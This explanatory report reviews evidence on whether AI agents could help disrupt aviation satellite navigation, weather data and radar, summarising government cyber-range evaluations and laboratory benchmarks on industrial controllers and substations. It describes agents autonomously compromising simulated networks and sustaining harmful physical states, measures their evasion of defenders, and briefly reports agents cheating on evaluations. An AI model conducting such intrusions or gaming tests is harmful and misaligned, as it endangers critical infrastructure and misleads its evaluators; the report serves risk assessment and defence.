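# Language models and cyberattacks on GPS, weather and air traffic radar systems: the evidence

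## How aviation uses GPS, radar and weather data, and what a language model agent does

Airliners rely on satellites for position and time, and air traffic controllers rely on ground radar to see where aircraft are. Weather services supply the information on wind, storms and visibility used to plan routes. All three run on computers and networks, and satellite navigation and radar also depend on radio signals.

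Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, including working computer code. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Developers have connected models to software tools that let them run commands on a computer, including commands that try to break into other computers. Whether a model could help someone disrupt the satellite navigation, weather data or radar that aviation uses depends partly on how each system can fail, and some of those failures have little to do with software.

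### One flight, from planning to landing

Some hours before an airliner leaves Boston for London, a dispatcher, the airline employee who plans the flight, needs the winds and temperatures along the route to calculate the flight time and fuel. Two World Area Forecast Centres supply them, one in the United States and one at the Met Office, Britain's weather service. According to the Met Office's *World Area Forecast Centre (WAFC)*, the centres issue global grids of wind, temperature, storm clouds, turbulence and icing in a format that flight planning software can read. The National Weather Service's *World Area Forecast System (WAFS) help* describes an American display of these grids for dispatchers, air traffic managers and the firms that write planning software. The service updates the display four times a day, after each run of its global forecast model.

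The dispatcher also needs to know what the weather will do at the airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States and sets the requirements for aviation weather products there. *Chapter 7. Safety of Flight*, part of the FAA's manual for pilots, distinguishes between observations (raw sensor readings), analyses (interpretations of those readings) and forecasts. The FAA's *Aviation Weather Services* lists four kinds of observation (surface, upper air, radar and satellite) and treats them as the basis of every forecast and briefing. Automated stations take the surface readings at American airports, and 123 local offices of the National Weather Service write forecasts for more than 700 airports, each valid for 24 or 30 hours.

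Airliners also collect weather data. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, coordinates a programme in which aircraft send more than half a million readings of temperature and wind a day. According to the WMO's *Aircraft-based observations*, national weather services check the readings and share them worldwide, and using aircraft data cuts errors in forecast models by up to 10 to 20 per cent. Readings from the Boston flight may therefore be used in forecasts for the flights behind it. American airlines must use weather sources that the FAA has approved for them. A commercial supplier that substantially alters the government's weather products needs a separate FAA qualification before an airline can rely on the altered versions.

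On the taxiway, the aircraft already has a position from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which include the United States' GPS, the European Union's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Tower controllers at some airports, including Boston, have a surface surveillance system that combines reports from several sensors into one target on a display, according to the FAA's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*. One of those sensors is a radar that can detect an aircraft whose transponder, the radio unit that answers radar queries, has failed.

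Controllers can track an aircraft in flight by several methods, which differ in what they require of the aircraft. Primary radar sends out radio pulses and detects the echo from the aircraft's body. The echo's delay gives the distance, and the position of the rotating antenna gives the direction. An aircraft 150 kilometres away returns its echo after about a thousandth of a second. Primary radar needs no equipment on the aircraft, but mountains, heavy rain and the curve of the earth can hide an aircraft, and a small one returns a weak echo. Secondary radar sends a query to the aircraft's transponder, which replies with an identifying code and, on suitably equipped aircraft, the altitude. The reply is much stronger than an echo, but it comes only from aircraft with a working transponder.

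With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft broadcasts its own position to ground stations and other aircraft about once a second, without being queried. The system is "dependent" because it relies on the aircraft's navigation equipment, which usually takes the position from GNSS. If the GNSS position is wrong, the broadcast position can be wrong too, but a primary radar echo still comes from the aircraft's actual location. The FAA's *The Terminal and Enroute Surveillance Technical Refresh Portfolio* lists backing up ADS-B and detecting aircraft that do not transmit among the reasons to keep ground radars in service.

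National Weather Service meteorologists work in all of the FAA's en-route control centres, and controllers rely largely on their forecasts when sending aircraft around storms, according to the National Weather Service's *Center Weather Service Unit*. Ground radar does not reach the flight over the middle of the Atlantic, so controllers use the positions that the aircraft reports. Near London, the crew can descend using an instrument landing system, which guides the aircraft with beams from transmitters beside the runway and does not use satellites.

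### How a receiver turns time into position

A GNSS receiver measures time and converts it into distance. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time together with its own position. The receiver registers when the signal arrives and computes:

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, according to *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A signal from directly overhead therefore takes roughly 67 milliseconds to reach the ground.

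One such distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Two spheres intersect in a circle, and a third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one of which the receiver can usually discard because it lies thousands of kilometres above the earth. This is the geometry in ESA's *How does it work?*, from the European Space Agency, and with a perfect clock in the receiver three satellites would be enough. Ordinary receivers do not have one. Their clock error, which can be written b, enters every measurement:

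measured distance to a satellite = true distance to that satellite + speed of light × b

The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, which together with b make four unknowns. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves together. This gives it accurate time as well as a position, which is why communications, finance and power networks use GNSS as a clock.

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, according to ESA's *Galileo* (2023), so a timing error of one microsecond, a thousand times longer, produces a range error of about 300 metres. If the error is in the receiver's own clock, it changes all four distances equally and the solution removes it. If it affects the signal of only one satellite, it shifts the computed position by an amount that depends on how the satellites are spread across the sky. For this reason, ground stations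 monitor the Galileo satellites' clocks continuously and send up corrections for rebroadcast every 100 minutes or less. This monitoring and correction does not help a receiver whose antenna picks up signals that did not come from a satellite.

### Three ways to disturb these systems

An attacker can disturb such a system by radio, through a computer network, or through false data from a source its users trust. The results may look the same on a controller's screen or in a cockpit.

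Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing transmits false satellite signals that make a receiver report a wrong position or time. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) treats both as growing problems and gives different advice for each. Equipment can detect jamming fairly easily because information goes missing. Spoofing may leave a believable position on the display, so crews have to look for indirect signs, such as navigation sources that disagree, a clock that has shifted or a false warning of terrain ahead. The remedy in both cases is to check position by means other than satellite navigation. Airliners carry inertial systems, which track the aircraft's own motion, but EASA warns that a position calculated from both inertial and satellite data can also drift. EASA also asks air navigation service providers to keep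 ground-based radio aids working.

Software plays a limited part in this. Code can shape a signal, but someone must still bring a transmitter within range of the target, and physics determines how strong the signal is at the antenna.

An intruder using a *computer network* reaches a machine that processes or carries the data, perhaps from another continent and without any transmitter. This mostly takes software skill, because finding a weakness, getting past a login and moving from one machine to the next are all tasks on computers. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that avionics (the electronic systems on board aircraft) are increasingly connected to systems on the ground. The possible consequences GAO lists include lost flight data, unauthorised access and altered data in the cockpit.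 GAO also states that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, but that statement does not cover ground systems or airline offices.

*False data from a trusted source.* Much of aviation's information passes through chains of suppliers, and the weather chain is the longest. A false reading that enters early can pass through normal channels even if every machine that forwards it is working properly. Producing a record in the right format takes modest software skill, but getting it past the checks takes knowledge of the weather and of the people who use the data. Weather services compare readings before sharing them, and a forecaster has reason to doubt a station that is out of line with its neighbours. An insider with legitimate access might need hardly any technical skill.

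Real cases can combine these routes. An aircraft that receives spoofed GNSS signals may broadcast the wrong position over ADS-B, so a radio attack reaches the ground as false data from a trusted source. An intruder who alters a forecast on a supplier's server first uses a network and then relies on the forecast being trusted. A language model may also help greatly with one step of an attack and hardly at all with the next, so it is more useful to ask what each step requires than to put the whole attack under one label.

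### IT, OT and the loop of an agent

Computer security distinguishes information technology (IT), which covers office systems such as mail, payroll and bookings, from operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST counts transportation systems and systems that measure the physical environment as OT, which would include radars and automatic weather stations. A typical OT device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and controls equipment such as pumps and valves. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats OT security separately because OT has unusual performance, reliability and safety requirements. For example, a control centre cannot restart a radar in use to install a repair, as an office can with a mail server.

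Initial access is an intruder's first way into a target network, such as a working password for one employee's account. It is seldom the goal. The intruder still has to learn how the network is laid out, gain wider permissions and reach the target machine, which may be behind another barrier. The FAA, for example, runs its IT and OT in four operating environments, and GAO describes each as a separate security perimeter. As long as the barriers between these environments hold, access to the administrative one doesn't give an intruder control of a radar display.

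An agent is a language model that runs tools and uses the results to choose its next step. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out any command in that text and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. Administrators and intruders can both use this loop. For example, an administrator might ask an agent to find out why a server has stopped responding. The agent checks whether the machine is switched on, looks at the error log, finds that the disk is full and proposes what to delete. The loop ends when the agent reports success, stops without succeeding or reaches its limit on time or money.

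The feedback makes a large difference on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, a system that cannot detect mistakes completes it about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). If the system can recognise a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole task about 95 per cent. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or lock an account, which prevents a second try. The agent can also act only through the tools someone has connected it to. With a network connection it can send commands to computers, but a person has to obtain and place a radio transmitter.

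Researchers test agents' abilities on a cyber range, an isolated simulated network where attacks endanger no one. The range's design affects what a result shows. Some tests give the agent access to the network at the start, which skips a step that may be difficult in a real attack. A range may also lack staff who watch for intruders, and it rarely reproduces an entire air traffic system with its controllers and spare radars.

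Uplift is what an attacker achieves with a model beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. Even a strong result on a range does not establish how large that uplift is. In an invented example, a model raises a beginner's chance of breaking into a certain network from 2 to 20 per cent and an expert team's chance from 90 to 92 per cent. The beginner gets the larger uplift, though the expert team remains more dangerous. Uplift can also be time saved or more targets attacked at once, which a success rate does not measure. It depends, too, on which models an attacker can obtain. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them outside the developer's control, so the developer can no longer watch for misuse or close an account.

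### Four claims about what a model has done

Statements about AI and cyberattacks often fail to distinguish between four claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a model can explain an attack, that it can plan one, that it has carried one out in a test, and that it has caused real-world harm.

A model explains an attack when it correctly describes how the attack works, as the account of spoofing above does in general terms. Safety bulletins and textbooks also contain such explanations, so a model's explanation matters only if it gives readers something they could not easily have found or understood otherwise. A plan goes further by putting steps in order and fitting them to a particular kind of target. Experts can grade a plan for plausibility, but a plausible plan may fail at the first step because a password has changed or the network differs from what the model assumed.

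An attack that an agent carries out on a cyber range is much stronger evidence of capability than a written plan, because the commands have worked on actual software and researchers can repeat the run and count the successes. But it is evidence about that network, with the tools, time and starting position the researchers chose.

Harm in the world requires a real target and real damage, but cases differ in what was damaged and how much the model contributed. An intruder who copies passenger records from an airline's office network has done harm, but every flight may still land on time. If a crew loses GNSS, the loss becomes dangerous only when the other sources of position and the controllers' radar fail to make up for it. An intruder may have used a model to translate messages, or an agent may have run most of the intrusion by itself, and a headline about an "AI attack" can refer to either.

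## Government tests of models on simulated networks

Much of the public evidence on what agents can do in tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that often examines new models before their release. AISI measures cyber ability with short tasks that each test one skill, and with cyber ranges, where an agent has to combine many skills to carry out a complete intrusion. The ranges imitate company networks and an industrial control system, but none imitates an airport or a weather office.

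### Short tasks timed against experts

Many of the short tasks are "capture the flag" challenges. Researchers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security weakness, and the agent passes if it finds the weakness, exploits it and returns the flag. In spring 2026 the suite had 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

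Scores have risen quickly in every tier. By the end of 2025 models passed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from less than 10 per cent two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, passed such tasks 73 per cent of the time.

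A pass rate depends on how hard the chosen tasks happen to be, so AISI also converts its results into human working time. It gives each task a length, which is the time a cyber expert would need for it. Experts worked through more than a third of the tasks against the clock. For the rest AISI relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low. From a model's successes and failures across the suite, AISI then estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If p(t) is a model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert the time t, its 80% time horizon is the length T at which

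p(T) = 0.8

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expects it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in the suite. The horizon measures the expert's working time, not the model's. It does not mean the model can do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes, since models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete some that people find hard.

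Each attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the cap. It keeps results comparable between older and newer models, and without it the newest models succeed so often that their estimated success rate never drops to 80 per cent within the suite, which leaves no horizon T to report. The published horizons therefore understate what a model can do with a higher token limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times as many.

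The suite also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt despite the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The suite's tasks are therefore too short to find the length at which these models start to fail.

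### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The two estimates look closer than they are, because growth compounds. With a starting horizon h and a doubling time of d months, the horizon after m months is

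h × 2^(m/d)

A horizon that doubles every eight months becomes 2.8 times as long in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes 5.9 times as long. A 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and more than 90 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI did not estimate a third doubling time. It wrote in May that it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models were at the limit of the test suite, so a precise estimate would have been hard to defend.

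The earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time comes from a small number of models, so a single unusual one could in principle have produced it. AISI checked by leaving out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering, which makes it less likely that the rate is specific to AISI's own tasks. Both series use human time as a measure of difficulty, however, so any general fault in that method would affect both.

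The token cap may matter more. In a further analysis published in mid-2026, AISI found that raising such limits changes both how capable the leading models look and how fast they appear to improve. A doubling time therefore applies to a particular token budget. Scores can also be too high. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a flag obtained by a trick is weak evidence of an agent's skill at intrusion.

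### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its first two ranges to test whether an agent can carry an intrusion from machine to machine over many steps. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in which the agent must get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the operational technology.

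The agent starts with access to the network on both ranges. AISI has described the ranges as small and undefended, and both contain vulnerabilities for the agent to find.

AISI first ran seven models on the two ranges, the oldest from August 2024 and the newest from February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved its performance by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by spending more on computing power, although each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

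In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, which means the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so the result does not show how it would have handled the controllers, and AISI warned against taking it as a sign that models cope badly with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either when AISI tested it a few weeks later. It completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in that first evaluation, and AISI reported 3 of 10 in its May update.

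The May update also included results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. These first completions came within weeks of the April results, without the release of a model under a new name.

The result concerns only one simulated plant. The agent moved from an IT network to the simulated equipment behind it, which is the step most relevant to an organisation that relies on the barrier between the two. Laboratory experiments on controllers are better evidence of whether it could then make physical equipment do something harmful, because that depends on the equipment.

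### What three successes in ten can establish

Ten attempts are few. Suppose that the newer checkpoint has some true success rate p on Cooling Tower, the share of attempts it would complete if AISI ran the range thousands of times. A result of 3 in 10 is the likeliest outcome if p is 30 per cent, but it could easily occur with a rate well above or below that. The Wilson interval, a common way to express this, contains every rate p for which the observed 0.3 lies within the ordinary play of chance:

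|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 10)

The square root is the standard deviation of the success share over ten attempts. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95 per cent of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Solving for p gives an interval from 10.8 to 60.3 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a model that completes the range anywhere from about one time in nine to about six times in ten.

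By the same calculation, six successes in ten on The Last Ones give an interval of 31 to 83 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the 11 to 60 per cent for the earlier checkpoint's three. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more between them would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower gives stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, but a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 28 per cent.

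The lower end of the interval matters more to a defender than its width. An attacker who can start again after each failure needs only one success, and at a success rate of 11 per cent, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one with a probability of about 90 per cent. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is true on an undefended range but often false elsewhere.

The interval describes chance on this one range and gives no margin for the difference between Cooling Tower and some other network.

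### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises organisations on computer security. AISI published the first result from the hardest of these ranges on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the simulated IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers gave it much stronger security controls than The Last Ones and did not plant a route through it, so an agent had to find one that they did not know about.

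Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try and then in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best score on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, failed every time.

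| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

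The Zero Energy result, 23 successes and no failures, is very unlikely to be luck. The models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behavior on its previous ranges. The models had no internet connection during the test, so they could not look up a solution.

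GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs would hardly deter a criminal group, but they exclude what the group would have to spend on getting into the network and obtaining a model without safeguards.

Several features of the test limit how far the result applies. OpenAI's protections against misuse were off, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could get the models to do. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest fixes. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. The most important problem was a setup error that let the models reach internal services from the start. AISI had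 meant them to begin outside the protected part of the network and break into outward-facing machines first. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started after the first breach.

Because of that mistake, the result does not show whether the models would have got into the network from outside. The rest of the result holds, because the models still had to gain administrative control of the research section by a route nobody had planned, past security controls that the NCSC had helped to review. AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

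Zero Energy is also an IT network with no industrial equipment, so in aviation its results are more relevant to the offices of an airline, airport or weather data supplier than to a radar. AISI's 3 in 10 result on Cooling Tower remains more relevant to operational technology.

### Defended networks

None of the three ranges had people watching the network and responding. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, looked at the alarms or acted on them.

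An agent on an undefended range can try one approach after another until something works. Suppose, for illustration, that each conspicuous action carries a 1 per cent chance that a defender notices and cuts the agent off. An agent that needs 50 such actions would complete them without being cut off about 61 per cent of the time, and one that needs 200 would do so about 13 per cent of the time. A test without defenders gives an agent no reason to avoid conspicuous actions, and the score does not distinguish a discreet run from one that would have set off many alarms. A 15-hour run would also give a watchful security team much of a day to spot it.

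AISI answers the suspicion that its tests are too easy by pointing to conditions that hold the scores down. It runs its agents in a simple surrounding program, limits their budgets and gives them no human help. Better software, more computing power or an experienced person steering the agent could all raise the scores. AISI called the Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

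Both points are right, but they apply to different targets. If a company has weak security and nobody monitoring its network, the missing defenders make little difference, and the scores probably do understate what a determined attacker could achieve with the same model. The missing defenders may matter more than everything on AISI's list when the target has a competent security team, and tests on a network without defenders cannot show how much more. It is fair to call the scores a "floor" for the model's ability, but not for the chance that an attack on a particular organisation succeeds.

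The security firm Irregular has published one of the few direct measurements of stealth. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of separate challenges. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the older model. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, it was 100 per cent, compared with 85. In evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51. These results come from one firm's challenges, but they suggest that models can become much better at breaking into systems without becoming better at staying hidden.

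Irregular also found that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that the same model took over a hardened network every time. The results probably differ because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI's network, Zero Energy, had strong controls, but one feature was disabled and there was an accidental opening at the start. Irregular used its own targets. Applying either result to a real network requires knowing how that network compares with the ones tested.

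In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argued that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. He noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he did not claim the Zero Energy test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

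Defenders also have limited time before similar abilities spread to models that no developer can supervise. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks, which test single skills, but only one from November 2025 on the ranges, which test long attacks. Based on a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

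AISI has been adding active defences to its ranges since the spring, and it plans to include monitoring and real-time incident response. Tests on these ranges could show how often an agent that succeeds on a network with no defenders still succeeds when someone is trying to stop it.

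## Laboratory tests on industrial controllers

AISI's Cooling Tower range tests whether an agent can get from an office network to simulated industrial equipment. Other researchers start with an agent that can already reach industrial equipment and test whether it can disrupt a physical process and keep it disrupted.

### From a command to a physical effect

A programmable logic controller (PLC) continuously repeats a short cycle of reading its sensors, running its program on the readings and sending commands to equipment such as a pump. The pump changes the water level in a tank, the sensors register the change, and the next cycle starts from the new readings.

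An intruder who writes a false value into the controller's memory may achieve nothing. The value may have no role in the process, like a counter that only maintenance staff use. If it does have a role, the controller's program may overwrite it in the next cycle. Suppose a cycle takes a tenth of a second and the pump raises the water by one millimetre a second. If a false command to run the pump lasts one cycle, it adds a tenth of a millimetre. A change that lasts longer can still fail, because the program responds to rising water, whatever the cause, by slowing the pump or opening a drain.

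An intruder who wants to overfill a tank has to keep working against equipment that engineers built to prevent overfilling, whereas the theft of a file from an office computer is complete once the file is copied. A test that ends when the controller accepts a command is therefore weak evidence that an attack would cause physical harm.

### PLCBench: real controllers, simulated plants

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, measured how often agents overcome this resistance. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, connected four physical, commercial PLCs from different manufacturers each to a computer simulation of a plant. The water and heat existed only in the simulation, so nothing could break.

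They simulated four processes: a single water tank, a heater, a tank in which both level and temperature matter, and a group of four connected tanks. Five models made three attempts at every pairing of controller and process:

5 models × 4 controllers × 4 processes × 3 attempts = 240 attempts

The agent had at most an hour and 100 actions for each attempt. The researchers gave it the controller's network address, a description of the process, the harmful state to bring about, and readings from the process during the attempt. They did not tell it how the controller communicates, which of the controller's stored values matter, or what the controller's program does. They also gave it network access to the controller, so the test does not cover initial access or the route through an office network.

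An attempt succeeded only if the harmful state, such as a tank filled above a target level, lasted 30 seconds without a break. Any interruption restarted the count. The researchers scored each attempt from their own records of the network, the controller and the simulated process, not from the agent's claims. Beforehand, they had run every pairing for an hour without interference to check that the harmful state did not arise by itself. They had also confirmed with their own script that an attacker who knew the setup could produce it, so an agent's failure cannot be explained by the task being impossible.

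### Where the attempts stopped

The agent sustained the harmful state in 75 of the 240 attempts, or 31 per cent. Another 98 ended before the agent read any valid data from the controller. In 62, the agent changed something relevant to the process but did not sustain the effect. In the remaining five, it could read data but never made a relevant change.

The overall rate is the product of three shares:

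share that read valid data × share of those that made a relevant change × share of those that sustained the effect

= 59% × 96% × 55% ≈ 31%

The middle share is high partly because the controllers, as the researchers set them up, accepted changes from anyone who could communicate with them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that operators limit which values a connection may change and reject changes that conflict with the state of the process. They did not test how well these measures would work.

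Almost all the early failures came from two of the four controllers. On the other two, agents read valid data in 118 of 120 attempts. On the third controller, agents found the right service in all 60 attempts but read data from it in only 12. On the fourth, they found the service in only 12 attempts and read data in all 12. Only two of the five models read data from either of these devices. Each controller used a different communication format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the device or the software available for it.

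In a further experiment, the researchers removed this obstacle by replacing the four devices with a software controller that communicated in the same way for all four processes. Agents then made a relevant change in all 60 attempts and sustained the effect in 30.

That 50 per cent is slightly below the 55 per cent on the real controllers, and the mix of models can explain the difference. GPT 5.5, the strongest of the five, converted 95 per cent of its relevant changes on the real controllers into lasting effects, and the other four together converted 38 per cent. GPT 5.5 also got through to the difficult controllers more often, so it made up more than a fifth of the attempts that reached this stage. With the five models in equal numbers, the expected rate would be

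0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 49%

The unfamiliar controllers kept many agents out but do not seem to have made the physical part of the task harder. Zhou and colleagues think an unfamiliar interface slows attackers down, but they advise operators not to rely on it to stop them.

### Keeping a process in a harmful state

Success in the physical part varied by process. Among attempts with a relevant change, agents succeeded in 25 of 34 with the single tank, 20 of 36 with the heater, 19 of 34 with the tank where level and temperature both mattered, and 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks.

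The four-tank task required the agent to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full. A change intended for one tank also disturbed the rest, and in 14 of the 33 attempts the agent never caused a disturbance that lasted even five seconds. In the two heat tasks, agents caused a five-second disturbance in 65 of 70 attempts but sustained the full objective in only 39. The heater's harmful range began just five degrees below the temperature at which the controller forced cooling, so an agent that overshot triggered the cooling.

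The successful attempts exposed two weaknesses in that protection. In these simulated plants, it reacted to extreme values, so it missed harmful states just below the limits. It also mostly checked each value separately, so it could miss harmful combinations. Where the consequences justify the cost, the researchers recommend a separate safety system that does not depend on values an intruder could change through the same controller.

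Agents also did better when they had more detailed readings from the process. When the researchers added these readings in 90 matched attempts on the two easier controllers, the share of relevant changes that led to a lasting effect rose from 44 to 64 per cent, although access to the controller had not become any easier. Operators need detailed readings too, so the practical advice is to keep permission to view a process separate from permission to control it.

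The average of 31 per cent hides large differences between models.

| Model | Successful attempts (of 48) | Pairings with at least one success (of 16) | Pairings with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounts for half of all the successes. It succeeded in all three attempts in nine of the 16 pairings, close to the eight expected from a model with a 79 per cent chance of success on every attempt (0.79³ × 16). However, its results varied by controller, from 12 successes in 12 attempts on the easiest to 6 in 12 on the hardest. The best model's rate matters more than the average when assessing the threat, because an attacker can choose the model. GPT 5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

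The researchers counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure and barred agents from certain actions that a real attacker could take, which kept the scores down. Other conditions made the task easier, since nobody was watching the plant and it had no security software. In 40 attempts the agent disturbed the process for five seconds but not for 30, and in a staffed plant an operator might also have stepped in during some of the successful attempts. The study did not measure operators' responses or damage to equipment.

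### CritBench: digital substations

Substations are the points in a power grid where equipment changes the voltage and switches lines on and off. In a digital substation, networked computers monitor the lines and open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, uses 81 tasks to test how well language models can work with such systems. In 30 tasks the model reads configuration files, in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in the other 21 it acts on a live software copy of a substation device, for example by opening a breaker.

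The researchers tested three OpenAI models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and averaged the scores over three runs. They also compared agents that had only general command-line tools with agents that had tools written for substation equipment.

| Model | All tasks | Live tasks, general tools only | Live tasks, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
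| Qwen3.5 | 76.6% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.4% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.9% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 43.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

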